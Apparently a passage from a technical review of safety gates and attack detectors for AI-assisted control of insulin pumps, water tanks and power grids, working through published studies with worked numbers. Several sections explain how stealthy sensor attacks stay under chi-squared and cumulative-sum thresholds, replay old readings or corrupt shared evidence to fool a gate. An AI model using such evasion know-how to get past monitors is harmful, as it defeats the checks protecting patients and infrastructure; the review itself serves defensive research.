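| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
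| Context-aware rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

The context-aware monitor recognised nearly every hazard, yet almost half of them happened anyway. The decision tree gave the longest warning of the four monitors, but it prevented fewer hazards than the context-aware monitor. It also caused 28 times as many new ones, because it raised alarms in most of the harmless runs. Each false alarm of too little insulin triggered a maximum dose that the patient did not need.

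A correct alarm can also come too late for the pump to help, and the glucose model that Singh and colleagues use shows why. Let *G* be the patient's glucose, *G*_b the resting level to which it tends to return, *S* the strength of that tendency and *X* the current effect of insulin. Without food, glucose changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *S*(*G*_b − *G*) − *XG*.

Suppose the resting level is 120 mg/dL and *S* is 0.028 per minute, their average value. At a glucose level of 70, the body raises glucose by 0.028 × 50 = 1.4 mg/dL a minute. If *X* is 0.03 per minute, insulin lowers it by 2.1 mg/dL a minute, so glucose still falls by 0.7 mg/dL a minute with the pump switched off. At that glucose level, stopping the pump is a safe fallback only if *X* is below 0.02 per minute, and *X* takes at least 28 minutes to halve at the model's average rate.

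Singh and colleagues build such conditions into the design of a conventional controller. They prove that glucose never leaves the safe range if the conditions hold and meals and estimation errors stay within known limits. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings could push the estimation errors past those limits. They have tested the controller only in simulation.

### Planning a route back to safety

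*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), the next step in this line of work, kept the conventional controllers and the safety rules but used neural networks to predict hazards and choose the corrective doses. It therefore pairs a learned gate with a conventional controller, the reverse of the Simplex designs.

One network predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes and another for the next two hours. If a predicted value is below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, the time left until then becomes the deadline for the correction. A planning algorithm from robotics tries small random steps until it finds a route from the patient's present state to the target region. Under the normal limits, glucose may fall by at most 5 mg/dL or rise by at most 3 mg/dL in each five-minute step. A third network turns the route into a series of doses, and the gate plans again if the patient's state moves too far from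 the route.

Suppose glucose is 100 mg/dL and the target region begins at 120. If glucose can rise by at most 3 mg/dL in each five-minute step, the route takes at least seven steps, or 35 minutes. This is feasible if the two-hour network predicted the hazard. If only the 30-minute network predicted it, the gate has at most six steps, so it relaxes the limits. Even then, the patient's glucose may not follow the route, because the pump can raise glucose only by withholding insulin.

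In reruns of 6,545 hazardous simulations, again without meals, KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of the hazards, while a gate that used only the rules prevented 50.9%. The rules can call for more insulin but can't specify the amount. A version that kept KnowSafe's predictions but replaced the planner and dose network with a single network prevented 88.5%, so the choice of correction mattered even when the warnings were the same.

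KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of 11,095 harmless runs and caused no new hazards. Another learned gate in the comparison prevented 85.4% of hazards, but it intervened in 96.9% of the harmless runs and made 21.3% of them hazardous. That gate would have looked good if engineers had counted only the hazards it prevented.

The planning and the doses are harder to verify than a fixed rule. Training penalizes the dose network whenever it breaks a safety rule, which makes violations less common but does not rule them out for a patient or an attack unlike those in the training data. Each patient also needs their own networks, which engineers must retrain when the patient's body or settings change.

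### The claim of no false negatives

In *KnowSafe*, the 30-minute network had no false negatives (missed hazards) in simulation. The two-hour network, which gives the more useful warning, missed 1.4% of hazardous runs in one simulator and 1.5% in the other. The paper's summary reports no false negatives and mentions two sets of real patient data as well as the simulations, but that result comes only from the simulations.

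One real dataset came from a clinical trial with 45 people, and the other covers more than 46,000 days from users of open-source systems. Zhou and colleagues used them only to test glucose predictions, because the data rarely contain hazards or adverse events. The typical errors were 6.35 and 7.69 mg/dL, close to the two-hour network's error of 7.20 in the UVA-Padova simulator, where the network missed hazards. The real data therefore do not support a claim of zero misses.

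If the 6,545 hazardous runs were independent, finding no misses among them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1 in 2,200. They are not independent, because they come from 20 simulated patients and a handful of fault types. The networks had also trained on those fault types. Although every hazard was detected, glucose still left the safe range in 472 runs, falling no lower than 65.7 mg/dL and rising no higher than 201.6 mg/dL.

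*KnowSafe* also includes a test against an adaptive attacker who knows the networks and pauses the attack whenever it would raise an alarm. Glucose stayed in range in every run, whereas a gate based on a glucose model failed in 5,026 runs. But the test covers only one way of hiding, and the attacker changed the controller's data but not the monitor's glucose readings.

Both gates use the controller's sensor, so they depend on uncorrupted readings. When the researchers corrupted the sensor, they added a separate detector and reconstructed the true readings from earlier data. The detector caught all the simulated attacks at a suitable threshold, but KnowSafe's success rate fell to 88.7%, and the share of runs with low glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. Reconstruction errors caused some of the drop in performance, and waiting for the detector also took up time.

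### A learned controller with a gate that only reduces doses

Zhou later worked on a system in which the controller itself learns. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) trained the controller by trial and error to recommend doses of up to 3 units. A neural network forecasts the next 30 minutes of glucose for each recommended dose, and the gate adds a safety margin based on the network's past errors. If the forecast glucose is too low or falls too fast, the gate looks for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives no insulin if it can't find one.

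This gate never increases a dose, so it cannot cause an overdose in the way the fixed maximum dose could. Its errors can still leave the patient with too little insulin, which is presumably why the forecast check is switched off when glucose is high and rising. However, an attacker who makes the sensor report high and rising glucose would disable the check when extra insulin is most dangerous, leaving only fixed limits, such as a cap on insulin on board.

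In the UVA-Padova simulator, glucose was below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time with the gated learned controller, compared with 21.8% with a standard industrial control method that had no gate. The lower figure is still more than twice the 4% limit that the American Diabetes Association recommends. Liu and colleagues did not test the learned controller without its gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. The check uses a 30-minute forecast, but insulin acts for hours, so a dose can pass and still cause low glucose later.

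### When a meal resembles a fault

The 2021 monitor and KnowSafe were tested overnight, without meals. In daily life, many artificial pancreas systems rely on users to announce their meals, and users sometimes forget. Glucose then rises without a matching insulin dose, much as it would if an attacker had blocked the pump.

Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, tried to recognise such meals in recorded data from five people whose system had a conventional controller. The researchers turned stretches of glucose and insulin readings into greyscale images, in which each pixel reflects how glucose at one time relates to insulin at another. A neural network then classified each image as coming from around a snack or from a few hours later. It was right in 60% to 69% of cases, depending on the person, compared with 50%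 for guessing. All the images came from 55 snacks, so even this result is uncertain.

The task was also easier than a gate's, because the network only had to distinguish meals from no meals. Ngabonziza and colleagues note that a faulty controller or pump can produce the same situation as a forgotten meal announcement. An alarm is far more likely to have an innocent cause than to result from an attack. *KnowSafe* cites about 14 reports of security vulnerabilities in artificial pancreas systems over a decade, compared with 92 FDA recalls and 2.73 million reports of adverse events.

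The right correction depends on why the glucose reading is rising. If the patient ate dinner and forgot to enter it, they need insulin. If the sensor is reading too high, extra insulin is dangerous. If the pump is leaking, commanding a larger dose may achieve little until someone repairs the leak, after which the patient receives the full amount. Glucose also rises rapidly when someone eats sugar to treat low glucose, and a maximum dose at that point could make it dangerously low again.

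Controllers built on language models face the same ambiguity. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) let language models control a simulated insulin pump for three days at a time without telling them about meals. Claude Opus 5.5, making one decision an hour, did best, scoring 73.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines time in range, low glucose and variability. OpenAPS scored 71.2. In some runs, the pump silently delivers too little insulin while the sensor reads increasingly high. Both faults can look like an unannounced meal, but a controller that kept adding insulin in response could cause an overdose. The simulated pump checks a command's size, its timing and the state of the device, but these checks do not replace a rule that accounts for the patient's glucose and insulin on board.

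### Errors in the insulin count

The rules also depend on a correct count of insulin on board. In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a bug in Trio, an open-source system with a conventional dosing algorithm, dropped some of the pump's deliveries from this count. A gate that used the count could approve a dose because it underestimated how much insulin was already active.

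Correcting the bug can cause an overdose if users keep their old settings. Users adjust their settings over weeks until the system works for them, and may unknowingly compensate for the error. Thresholds that a monitor learned from the faulty count would also be wrong once the count is corrected.

To measure the risk, Screven and colleagues ran the old and corrected software side by side for eight real users from March to December 2025. Only the old software controlled the pumps. The two counts of insulin on board differed noticeably in 0.43% of 328,146 calculations, and the difference was clinically meaningful in 0.03%, or about 100. The researchers then simulated the 24 hours after such differences, and at least 99% of the paired glucose values were close enough to make no clinical difference.

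Engineers could test a gate on real users in the same way, by recording the doses it would have replaced without letting it change them. The test would give false-alarm rates for ordinary days with meals, exercise and illness, which the simulated nights cannot provide. It would not show whether the replacement doses were safe, because no patient would have received them.

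## False alarms and hidden attacks in water systems

The insulin gate KnowSafe needed a separate attack detector when someone could falsify its glucose readings. The physics of a water tank is simple, which makes it easier to see how such a detector works and how much an attacker can hide from it. Suppose an AI system recommends when to open a tank's inlet valve, and a gate checks each recommendation against the level sensor. If an attacker makes the sensor read too low, the AI will keep recommending that the valve open, and the gate will approve. A detector that recognised the false readings could warn the gate in time. The studies in this section test such detectors, but none tests a complete gate on AI recommendations.

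### Predicting the water level

In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues reported attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research (*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*). In one of its tanks, the controller closes the inlet when the sensor reads 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so a reading 30 centimetres too low is enough to cause a spill.

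The detector predicts the level once a second from the balance of water:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank's base.

If water flows into a tank 2 litres a second faster than it flows out, and the tank's base measures 2 square metres, the level should rise by 1 millimetre a second. After a reading of 600 millimetres, the detector predicts 601 one second later. If the sensor then reports 603, the residual *r*, the difference between the measurement and the prediction, is 2 millimetres.

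Sensor noise and small flow errors produce residuals even when nobody is interfering. Suppose that these follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 1 millimetre. The chi-squared test computes

*z* = (*r*/*σ*)²

and raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, *z* is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed from the residuals instead of image features. In Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, the threshold follows from the false-alarm rate that the operators accept. For a single sensor and a rate of 1%, it is 6.63, which corresponds to a residual of 2.58 standard deviations. The residual of 2 millimetres gives *z* = 4 and raises no alarm.

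### Attacks that stay below the threshold

High detection rates can be misleading. In another part of the research plant, a pump adds acid to the water, and a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes. Urbina and colleagues connected a device to the plant's network, which did not authenticate messages, and used it to falsify the pH readings and the pump's signals. A detector with a simple model of the pH caught all of their first attacks. They then designed attacks that kept the detector's output just below the alarm threshold. Against a more detailed model of the same type, such an attack could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm. With the best model they tried, this took just over five minutes.

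An attack designed in this way has a detection rate of zero against any detector, so the rate cannot show which detector is better. Researchers instead calculate how much damage the attacker can do without being detected. Hashemi and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole system and can read and change every sensor value. They compare this to designing a building for an earthquake that occurs once in a thousand years. The measure of damage is the set of states, such as water levels, that the attacker can drive the system into.

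A zero-alarm attack keeps *z* at or below the threshold at every reading, which limits the false data the attacker can insert each time. But it also removes the usual false alarms. With one reading a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, operators normally get about 36 false alarms an hour, and they might notice if these stopped.

A more careful attacker exceeds the threshold exactly as often as noise would. Hashemi and colleagues call this a hidden attack. The attacker can match the alarm rate and still exceed the threshold by any amount. In the tank, the attacker could lower the reading by 30 centimetres in one step and raise a single alarm, which would look like one of that hour's 36 false alarms. The next prediction would start from the false reading, so the residuals would return to normal.

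The damage from such attacks therefore has no upper bound. Hashemi and colleagues bound only the portion that stays below the threshold, and get the same limit as for a zero-alarm attack. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, note that preventing arbitrarily large damage requires additional detection methods. A second alarm for physically impossible jumps would be one way to stop the 30-centimetre step.

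### How a small error accumulates

Every second, a zero-alarm attacker can lower the tank's reading by up to 2.58 millimetres relative to the prediction. Each prediction builds on the last false reading, so the errors add up. The reading can be 25.8 centimetres too low after 100 seconds and 30 centimetres too low after just under two minutes.

Now suppose the operators reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. The average time between false alarms rises from 100 seconds to about 17 minutes, but the threshold rises to 3.29 standard deviations. This gives the attacker about 28% more room, and the 30 centimetres now take about a minute and a half. One false alarm a day would require a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations, which gives the attacker 70% more room than at 1%. These increases are small relative to the drop in false alarms, but only if large residuals are as rare as the normal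 distribution predicts.

A tank is an unfavourable case because its errors do not fade. If a tenth of any error disappeared at each step, the error from a hidden push of 2.58 millimetres a step would level off at about 26 millimetres. Hashemi and colleagues restrict their analysis to systems in which disturbances fade, because otherwise the effect of a hidden attack may grow without limit.

### The cumulative-sum test

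The chi-squared test judges each reading separately, so a residual of 2 millimetres passes every time, even if it recurs for an hour. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, keeps a running total *S* that starts at zero and changes with each reading:

*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*).

The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero. The constant *b* allows for normal noise. With *b* = 1 millimetre and a threshold of 5 millimetres, each residual of 2 millimetres adds 1 millimetre to *S*, so starting from zero, the sixth such reading in a row triggers an alarm.

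*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) traces the test to the statistician E. S. Page, who built on Abraham Wald's work of the 1940s. Murguia and Ruths warn that if *b* is too small, *S* climbs steadily until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. For a single normally distributed residual, the average of |*r*| is about 0.8 standard deviations, so *b* must exceed that.

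An attacker who knows this test can use up the threshold once, with a large first error, but must then keep each further error at or below *b*. Over *n* readings, the total hidden error is at most the threshold plus *nb*. The table compares the two tests on the tank, with *b* set to 1 millimetre. Cumulative thresholds of 5, 7.5 and 10 millimetres give at least the stated times between false alarms if the residuals are independent and normally distributed.

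| Average time between false alarms | Hidden error after 100 seconds, chi-squared | Hidden error after 100 seconds, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 25.8 cm | 10.5 cm |
| 17 minutes | 32.9 cm | 10.8 cm |
| 2.8 hours | 38.9 cm | 11.0 cm |

With the cumulative test, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only half a centimetre to the error an attacker can hide, because the threshold affects the first error and not the lasting rate. But the test only slows the attacker, since a lasting error of 1 millimetre a second still adds up to 30 centimetres in about five minutes.

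Tunga and colleagues studied a compromise that adds up *z* over a fixed number of recent readings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker can sustain an error of about 1.5 standard deviations per reading with a window of 10 readings, and about 1.2 with a window of 100. But the longer window allows larger single errors. One residual can reach nearly 12 standard deviations without an alarm if the other 99 are zero.

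### Comparing detectors by hidden damage

A detector can always reduce the damage from hidden attacks by raising more false alarms, so a fair comparison of detectors has to hold one of the two constant. Urbina and colleagues proposed plotting the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

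They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because a cumulative test may take several readings to reach a decision, which makes a rate per decision hard to interpret. An operator also understands "one false alarm every three hours" more easily than a percentage, which can look deceptively small when attacks are rare.

The comparison of the two kinds of test on the real tank used 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. With a test that judged each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill even when set to an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, which is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have produced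 only about three false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues set *b* to 0.002, apparently in metres. By their formula, an attacker could then hide 2 millimetres in each one-second reading, which adds up to 30 centimetres in two and a half minutes. They do not explain why attacks lasting 40 minutes did not reach that figure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the cumulative test is the better one than that it would have prevented every possible spill.

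The ranking also held on recorded data from a large water utility in the United States. Urbina and colleagues captured more than 200 gigabytes of its network traffic, including messages from over 100 controllers, and calculated how far an attacker could have falsified the signals without being detected. The cumulative test again allowed less undetected falsification. Predicting a signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past reduced it further, as long as the attacker falsified only one of the two. Nobody attacked the utility, so these data are more informative about false alarms than about damage.

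None of these tests works against an attacker who controls every sensor and every pump or valve. Such an attacker can report exactly the readings the model predicts while driving the plant into any state. Attacks on a pump alone are harder to hide, because the attacker cannot fully predict the readings from the uncompromised sensors.

### Choosing the threshold at random

An attacker must know a threshold to stay just below it. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the defender draw a new threshold at random at the start of each period. The attacker knows the possible thresholds and how likely each is, but not which one is in use.

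Suppose a strict threshold limits hidden damage to 100 units and causes false alarms that cost 10 units per period. A loose threshold allows 128 units of hidden damage, but its false alarms cost only 1 unit per period. If the defender uses the loose threshold in 78% of periods, an attacker who attempts 128 units of damage succeeds 78% of the time and gains about 100 on average. An attacker who attempts 100 units always succeeds and gains 100. The attacker therefore does no better than against a permanently strict threshold, while the average cost of false alarms falls from 10 units to about 3.

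Randomising is worthwhile only if attacks are likely enough. In this example, if the probability of an attack in a given period is below about 7%, the defender should always use the loose threshold, because the savings on false alarms outweigh the extra damage. Umsonst and colleagues derive the general condition and apply the method to a simulated four-tank process.

The model assumes that a detected attacker gains nothing. In a real plant, the alarm that reveals the larger attack sounds while the strict threshold is in use, which is also when false alarms are most frequent. If the operators dismiss it as another false alarm, or if the tank has already overflowed, randomizing the threshold has helped little.

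### Warnings without detection

Another approach is to measure how much harm an undetected attacker could currently do, without trying to determine whether one is present. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, tested this on a simulated chemical plant. An attacker slowly lowered a reactor's level reading, and the controller responded by adding liquid. The reactor overflowed about 37 hours after the attack began, and the chi-squared test had raised no alarm.

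Their method calculates the region in which the plant's true state could lie if someone were hiding an attack. It then predicts the plant's behaviour for about the next 15 minutes and checks whether this region overlaps with unsafe conditions. The result is a suspicion score:

suspicion = unsafe share of the region / (1 + number of steps until the overlap).

The score is 0.5 if half of the region is already unsafe, and 0.05 if half of it will become unsafe only nine steps from now. The method gave a high-level warning 19 hours before the reactor overflowed. In a second attack, which raised the reactor's pressure, the warning came 13 hours before the damage.

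A low-level warning was active for most of the time before the first attack. Azzam and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the method less usable, and suggest that operators respond by collecting data and checking for intruders. A high-level warning could justify a stronger measure, such as switching to a trusted backup controller. The researchers consider ordinary false-alarm measures unsuitable for the method because they do not present it as an attack detector. But operators would still need to know how often it would lead them to switch controllers unnecessarily, and a test with two simulated attacks cannot show that.

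### A physics-based detector written by an AI agent

The water balance of one tank is easy to write down, but a whole network needs many such relations, and engineers have usually had to derive them by hand. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) gave this task to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a problem in many steps. They used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

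The agent reads a description of the plant and proposes relations that should hold in normal operation. For example, a pump's flow should match its on/off status and the rise in pressure across it. The agent writes each relation as a formula, and software fits the unknown constants, such as the area of a tank, to normal data. The software then tests the formula on other normal data and reports how often it would raise a false alarm. It also shifts or inverts some signals to see whether the formula reacts. The agent revises or discards weak formulas and submits between 4 and 24 formulas without ever seeing data from an attack.

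The finished detector averages the size of each residual over a short time and scales it so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour. It raises an alarm when the largest of these values passes a threshold. Detection doesn't use the language model, so nobody can manipulate the model while the plant is running. An engineer can read every formula and see which one caused an alarm. A session with Opus took just over three minutes, and the resulting detector processed three months of hourly data in 33 milliseconds.

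The tests used BATADAL, a public benchmark with simulated data from a water network called C-Town. It has 43 signals, including tank levels, pump flows and pressures. The agent worked from a year of normal data, and the main test covered three further months with seven attacks. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared the results by F1, which combines precision *P* with the detection rate *R*, also called recall:

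F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. The detectors written by Opus averaged 0.878, and those written by Sonnet 0.731. The best of six statistical and neural-network detectors, principal component analysis (PCA), scored 0.504. PCA learns how the signals usually vary together. Its precision was slightly higher than the Opus detectors' (0.904 compared with 0.885), but it raised an alarm in only 35% of the attacked hours, while the Opus detectors did so in 87%.

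The table shows the share of each attack during which the detectors raised an alarm.

| Attack | Concealment | PIA with Opus | PIA with Sonnet | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | False readings | 85% | 77% | 30% |
| 9 | False readings | 82% | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | False readings | 96% | 51% | 25% |
| 13 | False readings | 99% | 95% | 17% |
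| 14 | Reported level stays normal | 19% | 17% | 23% |

The advantage comes from the concealed attacks. In attack 13, the attacker replayed old readings from one pumping station, which were inconsistent with the live pressure at the station next to it. In attacks 9 and 12, a tank's reported level was inconsistent with the pressures at the valve and pumps connected to it.

This kind of comparison also stops small errors from accumulating. A level reading that has drifted 30 centimetres too low differs by 30 centimetres from the level implied by an untampered pressure gauge, however slowly it drifted, so the attacker has to falsify the gauge too. Attack 14 avoided the need for this by changing a tank's level reading only on its way to a controller. The level reported to the operators stayed normal, and every detector missed most of the attack.

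### False alarms and gaps in the PIA tests

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues do not report the time between false alarms. A precision of 0.885 means that 11.5% of the hours with an alarm were false alarms. If attacks took up about a fifth of the three months, there were roughly 50 false-alarm hours among 1,750 normal ones, or one every day and a half. With a single three-day attack a year, the same false-alarm rate would lower precision to about 20% and would lower F1 too. F1 on this benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms a utility would get.

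The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. When the agent had the plant description but could not test its formulas on data, F1 fell by 0.28 for Opus and 0.22 for Sonnet. The formulas were sensible but too loose for this network. In another test, the agent had the data but only a one-sentence description and signals with meaningless names. Opus still reached an F1 of 0.858, and Sonnet reached 0.842, higher than its score with the full description. The researchers do not explain Sonnet's improvement. The full description did help Opus locate attacks. The formula behind each detected attack involved the attacked component in every case with the description, compared with 71% of cases without it.

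BATADAL has been public since 2018, so another possible explanation is that the language models recalled solutions from their training data. The anonymous signals make this somewhat less likely, because recalling a solution would be harder without the names of the tanks and pumps.

None of the six competing detectors used physical relations written by an engineer, so the results do not show whether the agent can match an expert. The attackers also did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who obtained the readable formulas would know which readings to falsify together, and could keep every averaged residual just below its threshold. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that the overlapping formulas would force such an attacker to falsify readings far beyond the component under attack. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much damage the attacker could still do.

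### What a gate could do with the alarm

Urbina and colleagues call the response to alarms one of the biggest challenges for future work. In an earlier study, some of them had the controller ignore the sensors after an alarm and estimate the plant's state from its own commands. They focused on ensuring that responding this way to a false alarm would never make the plant unsafe. A gate that overrides an AI's recommendations would need the same assurance.

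Even before an alarm occurs, a gate could also use the limit on hidden damage by adding the largest possible hidden error to the reading. With the cumulative test from the worked example, this error is 10.5 centimetres after 100 seconds, so the gate would stop filling the tank at a reading of just under 1 metre. After five minutes it would have to stop at a reading of about 0.8 metres, where the ordinary controller stops anyway, and after ten minutes at about 0.5 metres. The tank would soon be of little use unless an independent measurement, such as a separate float switch, regularly confirmed the true level.

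## Checking an AI agent's requests to an electricity grid

In the water studies, a detector raised an alarm and people decided what to do. Researchers working on electricity grids have tested gates that predict the physical effect of an AI system's request and then approve or reject it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines how such a gate fails when it uses the same false measurements as the AI, and how a few independent readings can prevent most of these failures.

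In this study, a language-model agent handles requests to feed more solar power into a local grid. The grid operator caps how much power each solar unit may export, and the requests are to raise these caps. Extra power raises the voltage on nearby lines, and too high a voltage can damage equipment. The study's limit is 1.05 times the nominal voltage, which would be 252 volts on a 240-volt supply. The gate therefore has to predict whether the voltage will stay below this limit everywhere if the solar units export more.

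### Predicting the effect of a command

Gates of this kind use a digital twin, a computer model of the network. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a simple gate for a simulated network with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The AI can ask to change a generator's output, open a line or disconnect some customers. The gate calculates the resulting power flows and rejects any command that would overload a line, cut off part of the network or break another fixed limit. It ignores the text that led to the command, so it works the same way whether the AI made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

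Rafy tested the gate with a random generator of commands instead of a language model. In 500 simulated attacks, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. A filter for suspicious phrases let through 210 of the unsafe commands, and the gate let through none. But the gate and the test used the same model, data and limits to decide which commands were safe, so this result shows only that the software follows its own rules.

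The more informative test gave the gate wrong data. When every line could carry 20% less power than its recorded limit, the gate approved 30% of the unsafe commands. If a line's recorded limit is 100 megawatts and its true limit is 80, for example, the gate will approve a command that leaves the line carrying 90 megawatts. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, the gate approved only 5.6% of unsafe commands, probably because errors at different buses partly cancelled out.

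Physical checks work much better when the data are right and only the AI is wrong. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a rural network run by three AI programs. One forecasts demand and solar output, one estimates voltages, and one controls batteries and solar units. The simulation adds errors to the programs' messages, such as a number in the wrong unit, but leaves the meter readings unchanged. One of these errors raised the voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value.

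Without a gate, voltages were outside the permitted range 0.07% of the time, counted over all buses and 15-minute steps. Two standard checks, a test for inconsistent measurements and a comparison with a digital twin, reduced this to 0.0002% when combined with a step that corrects unsafe actions. A more elaborate detector built by Bahi and Masrur reduced it to zero, but the difference between zero and 0.0002% could be due to chance. Their detector missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent, and false measurements can also be internally consistent.

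### How the gate estimates the voltage

Utilities don't measure the voltage at every bus. They infer it from the available measurements, a process called state estimation. Dehghanpour, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems*, describe the usual method, weighted least squares. It chooses the voltages *x* that minimise

*J* = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / *σ*ᵢ².

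Here *z*ᵢ is a measurement, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the value it should have if the voltages are *x*, and *σ*ᵢ is its typical error. Accurate measurements have a small *σ*ᵢ, so they influence the estimate more.

The smallest possible *J* shows how well the measurements fit together. The standard bad-data test is the chi-squared test from the water tank example, but it compares measurements with each other instead of with a prediction from the past. If the noise is normally distributed, *J* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of measurements and *n* is the number of unknowns, so the test's threshold depends on both numbers (Xiao and Weng, 2026, *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*).

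Suppose that the only unknown is the voltage at one bus, which is really 1.042, and that two sources report it. Then *m* − *n* = 1, and the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% is 6.63, as for the tank's single sensor. For two sources,

*J* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

If a solar unit with a typical error of 0.003 falsely reports 1.030 and a second meter of the same accuracy reports 1.042, then *J* = 0.012² / (0.003² + 0.003²) = 8.0, and the test raises an alarm.

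Local grids often lack the second meter. According to Dehghanpour and colleagues, they have few measuring instruments for their size, and operators fill the gaps with stand-in values based on past consumption. These values are not very accurate. If the second source is a stand-in with a typical error of 0.02, *J* falls to 0.35, which raises no alarm. The estimate is about 1.030 because the calculation gives the solar unit's reading 98% of the weight. The bad-data test therefore does little to check a measurement that few other sources can confirm.

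More measurements help only if the attacker cannot falsify them to match. In Xiao and Weng's geometric description, physical laws allow only certain combinations of measurements, and *J* is the distance from the received measurements to the nearest allowed combination. If false data match another allowed combination, *J* need not rise. Every detector that checks only whether measurements are consistent has this limit, which makes stealthy attacks possible, as in the water plants.

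### When the AI and the gate share evidence

An AI agent and its gate share evidence if one corrupted measurement or record misleads both. When they do, their agreement is not evidence that a request is safe. Suppose false telemetry puts the voltage at 1.030. Because this is well below the limit of 1.05, the agent asks to release more solar power. The gate also starts from 1.030, predicts a rise of 0.015 and approves the request because the result, 1.045, is within the limit. But the true voltage is 1.042, so the same rise takes it to 1.057, which is over the limit.

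Engineers met a related problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software reliable by running several separately written versions and following the majority. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. In a million random tests, six programs never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed together.

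Those programs all received correct inputs. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. If the agent and the gate rely on the same evidence and it is wrong, they can fail together even if neither contains a mistake.

### What false solar data did to the ordinary gate

Xia tested this failure on a standard benchmark, a simulated feeder (a local distribution network) with 123 buses. The simulator calculates the true voltages, but the gates receive only measurements and network records. The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, as each would bring the voltage to within 1% of the limit. The ordinary gate combined a digital twin with bad-data tests. When the data were correct, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones.

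In the main attack, the attacker can change, within set bounds, the data that solar units and similar equipment send to the grid operator through cloud services. The attacker cannot change the utility's own meters, its records or the gate. In half of the cases, no reported voltage changed by more than 0.53%. Even so, the ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without the attack, it would have rejected 99% of them. When the attacker controlled only the data from the company making the request, the gate approved 39%.

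A stricter limit blocks more unsafe requests, but it also rejects too many safe ones. With a safety margin of 0.5%, the gate still approved 71% of unsafe requests during the attack, and it rejected 51% of safe requests in normal operation. With a margin of 1%, it approved 22% of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. Requesting new readings from the solar units hardly helped, because the attacker controls those readings too.

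The study is a single-author preprint that uses only one feeder. All the requests came from one part of the feeder that holds half of its solar capacity. The simulation covers single moments, so it doesn't show how voltages change over time. The exact percentages could differ considerably on another network. The failure itself is less surprising, since it follows from the known limits of bad-data tests.

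### Starting from an independent reading

Xia's remedy is called evidence-independent verification. It uses voltage readings from smart meters, which the attacker in the study cannot change. The gate adds the predicted rise to the meter reading instead of to the estimate. It approves a request only if, at every meter it checks,

reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05 + *τ*.

The tolerance *τ* was zero in the main tests. In the example, the independent meter reads 1.042, and adding the rise of 0.015 gives 1.057. The gate therefore rejects the request, which it would have approved at 1.045.

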